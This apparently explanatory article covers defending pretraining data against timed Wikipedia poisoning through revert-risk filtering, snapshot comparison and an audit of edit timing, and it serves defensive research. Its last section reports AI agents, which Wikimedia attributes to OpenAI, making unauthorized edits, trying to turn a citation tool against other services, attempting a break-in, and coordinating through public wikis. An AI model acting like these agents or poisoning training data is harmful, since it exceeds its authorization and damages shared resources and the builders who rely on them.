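Wikimedia's revert-risk scores can be used without waiting for editors to act. For *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023), Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues trained a model on edits in 47 languages from the first half of 2022, using the changed text and details about the edit and its author. They tested it on just over a million edits from the following week, about 7% of which editors reverted.

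The main measure was the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen reverted edit a higher score than a randomly chosen edit that stayed. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The new model scored 0.88, compared with 0.84 for ORES, the system Wikipedia was using at the time. When the new model was set to catch 75% of reverted edits, 28% of the edits it flagged had really been reverted, compared with 22% for ORES. At that setting, if 70 of 1,000 edits were later reverted, the new model would flag about 190 edits, including 53 of the 70.

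A score alone would therefore be an inefficient way to clean a whole snapshot. English Wikipedia received 174,012 revisions on 15 March 2026, according to data from xcollazo. If editors revert 7% of them, and reverts made within a week take about four hours on average, then at any given moment roughly 2,000 pages, including talk pages and other pages that aren't articles, contain an edit that will soon be reverted. At its 75% setting, the model wrongly flags about one good edit in seven. Applied to all seven million articles, it would flag about a million good ones to catch 1,500 bad ones. Its error rate on older revisions may be different, but it would still flag far more good articles than bad ones.

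The builder would flag far fewer articles by scoring only those edited in the last day before the copy. At most about 33,000 would be flagged, and the builder would use an older version of each. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* describes a similar use of the scores, to choose which recent edits to show moderators.

The scores are also harsher on edits by people without an account. In the test data, editors reverted these edits about eight times as often as edits by registered users, but the model flagged them 9.5 times as often and ORES 20 times as often. A builder who rejects edits with high scores would lose a larger share of the good edits made without an account than of those made by registered users. The model doesn't cover new pages, so it would not have scored the invented article on Amberlisihar. Identity reverts can't help with new pages either, because they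 have no earlier version to restore. A builder can instead remove articles that editors have deleted since the snapshot.

Wikimedia Enterprise also scores articles on how much their text needs references and how risky their references are. These scores are part of what it calls credibility signals, which also include information about the editor. In *What are Credibility Signals*, Wikimedia Enterprise says they are "not filters, rankings, or value judgements". The signals give builders the sort of context that editors use, and each builder has to choose a cut-off and test how many good edits it rejects.

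### What the check costs

The main difficulty is the size of the history, which had reached about 1.34 billion revisions for English Wikipedia by March 2026. But a builder needs checksums for the whole snapshot and full text only for the articles that have to be replaced, perhaps 2,000 for English.

A builder can't find all reverts by listing only recent revisions, because a revert may restore a version from years ago. In xcollazo's test, 8,931 of the edits made on 15 March 2026 matched an earlier version of the same page, but only 3,491 matched one first saved in the previous 48 hours. Some of the 8,931 matches are page moves and other false reverts, but a builder who looked back only two days would still miss many real ones.

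Waiting for later edits has little downside, since many builders use old snapshots anyway. The Olmo 3 team, for example, could have checked its old copy against more than two years of later edits without delaying anything. Builders who need recent news would lose more, because the newest text is the most likely to be replaced or held back.

A simpler check compares two monthly snapshots and doesn't need the revision history. The builder keeps only the sentences that appear in both, so a false sentence gets through only if it is live when each snapshot is copied. This also catches distant reverts, since it compares sentences rather than whole pages. However, it deletes every sentence added or rewritten during the month, including good ones, which leaves gaps in the text. It would suit builders who want reliable text more than complete or current articles.

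### Whether any training set does this

*Wiki-Reliability* is a precedent for the filter, though it wasn't made to prepare text for pretraining. It collects articles to which editors have added or removed warnings about unreliable content, and excludes all reverted revisions so that malicious changes to the warnings don't affect the labels.

No public pretraining set is clearly known to choose revisions this way. Enterprise's Hugging Face dataset comes closest because it keeps the revision IDs and the scores, but its description doesn't mention filtering by them. Builders who flatten other snapshots into plain text can still run the check if they keep the original snapshot or at least the revision IDs. Closed developers may filter Wikipedia without saying so.

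### Using the same records to look for attacks

Reverts can also show whether anyone has tried to poison a snapshot. Ordinary vandals don't know when a program will copy an article, so they should make about as many bad edits just before the copy as just after it. An attacker who times edits to the copy would increase only the number before it.

To run the test, an auditor estimates each article's copy time from a finished snapshot, as in the sawtooth analysis. For each edit that editors soon reverted, the auditor then calculates

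d = e − t,

the time of the edit minus the copy time of its article. A d of −20 minutes means that the edit came 20 minutes before the copy. Without an attack, a chart of these values should be smooth around zero. An attack would appear as a peak just below zero. Because copy times are uncertain, the auditor should leave out edits made within the interval in which the copy could have taken place, and compare the hours on either side.

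If 7% of English Wikipedia's roughly 174,000 daily edits are later reverted, that is about 500 an hour. Across all articles, the number of reverted edits made in the hour before each article is copied should be about 500, and so should the number made in the hour after. Chance alone would typically make the two counts differ by about 30, so 100 extra bad edits before the copies would probably stand out. Poisoning 250 pages would take about 3,800 attempts, which would make the first count several times larger than the second. But the test would not detect a single timed edit to a politician's article.

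The number of edits also varies with the time of day and the day of the week. An auditor could allow for this by comparing the hours before a snapshot with the same hours in weeks without one. This matters more for the newer exports, where all articles probably share one cut-off, so the edits just before it all fall in the same hour of the same day.

The test depends on editors noticing the bad edits, so it can't detect false claims that stayed up. An administrator may also have deleted a revision, which removes its checksum from the data. Auditing an old run requires a surviving copy of the snapshot it used or of that snapshot's edit records. The archived records from April 2017 could provide a baseline from years before the attack was published.

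It isn't clear whether anybody has run this test. Carlini and colleagues looked for past attacks on image datasets but report no similar search for Wikipedia. In CC3M, a set of about three million captioned images, they searched for domains that had changed hands and now returned different images. They found one, which belonged to a company that had bought the name to show advertisements. They found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M either.

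*Editorial governance under pressure* (2026) studied US politicians' Wikipedia pages during the 2024 election by combining revert-risk predictions with a method for finding sudden changes in a data series. The researchers also labelled more than 1,700 edits by hand. An auditor could use the same combination to examine edits made near copy times.

### The OpenAI agents on Wikimedia's sites

In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation reported unauthorized edits to its wikis by AI agents that it believes OpenAI operated. It investigated after other organisations disclosed that OpenAI's agents had used public wikis to coordinate. Almost all the edits it found were tests in sandboxes, pages where people can practise editing. None were on pages that general readers see.

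A few edits changed the configuration of a citation tool. The Foundation thinks these were potentially malicious attempts to make the tool fetch data from other services. Agents also tried and failed to break into the Foundation's public note-taking tool. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits* (2026) reports that they made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of Wikidata's query service in May. The Foundation found no evidence that agents had coordinated through its systems or compromised any data.

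This was not frontrunning poisoning, because the agents didn't put false text into articles and the Foundation doesn't report that they timed edits to a snapshot. The changes to the citation tool seem to have been meant to get data out of other services, not to put text into a training set. A shared sandbox could still get into a snapshot, because the commonly used articles file includes some project pages, but builders who want encyclopedia text usually remove these.

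The incident does bear on how large an attack could be. Editors can easily block one person who makes thousands of edits, but the Foundation warns that groups of agents could make misleading edits on a scale that is hard for defenders to manage. It also says the activity was difficult to trace to its source. An audit of copy times would have the same problem, because an excess of bad edits before the copies could show that somebody had timed the edits, but not who.
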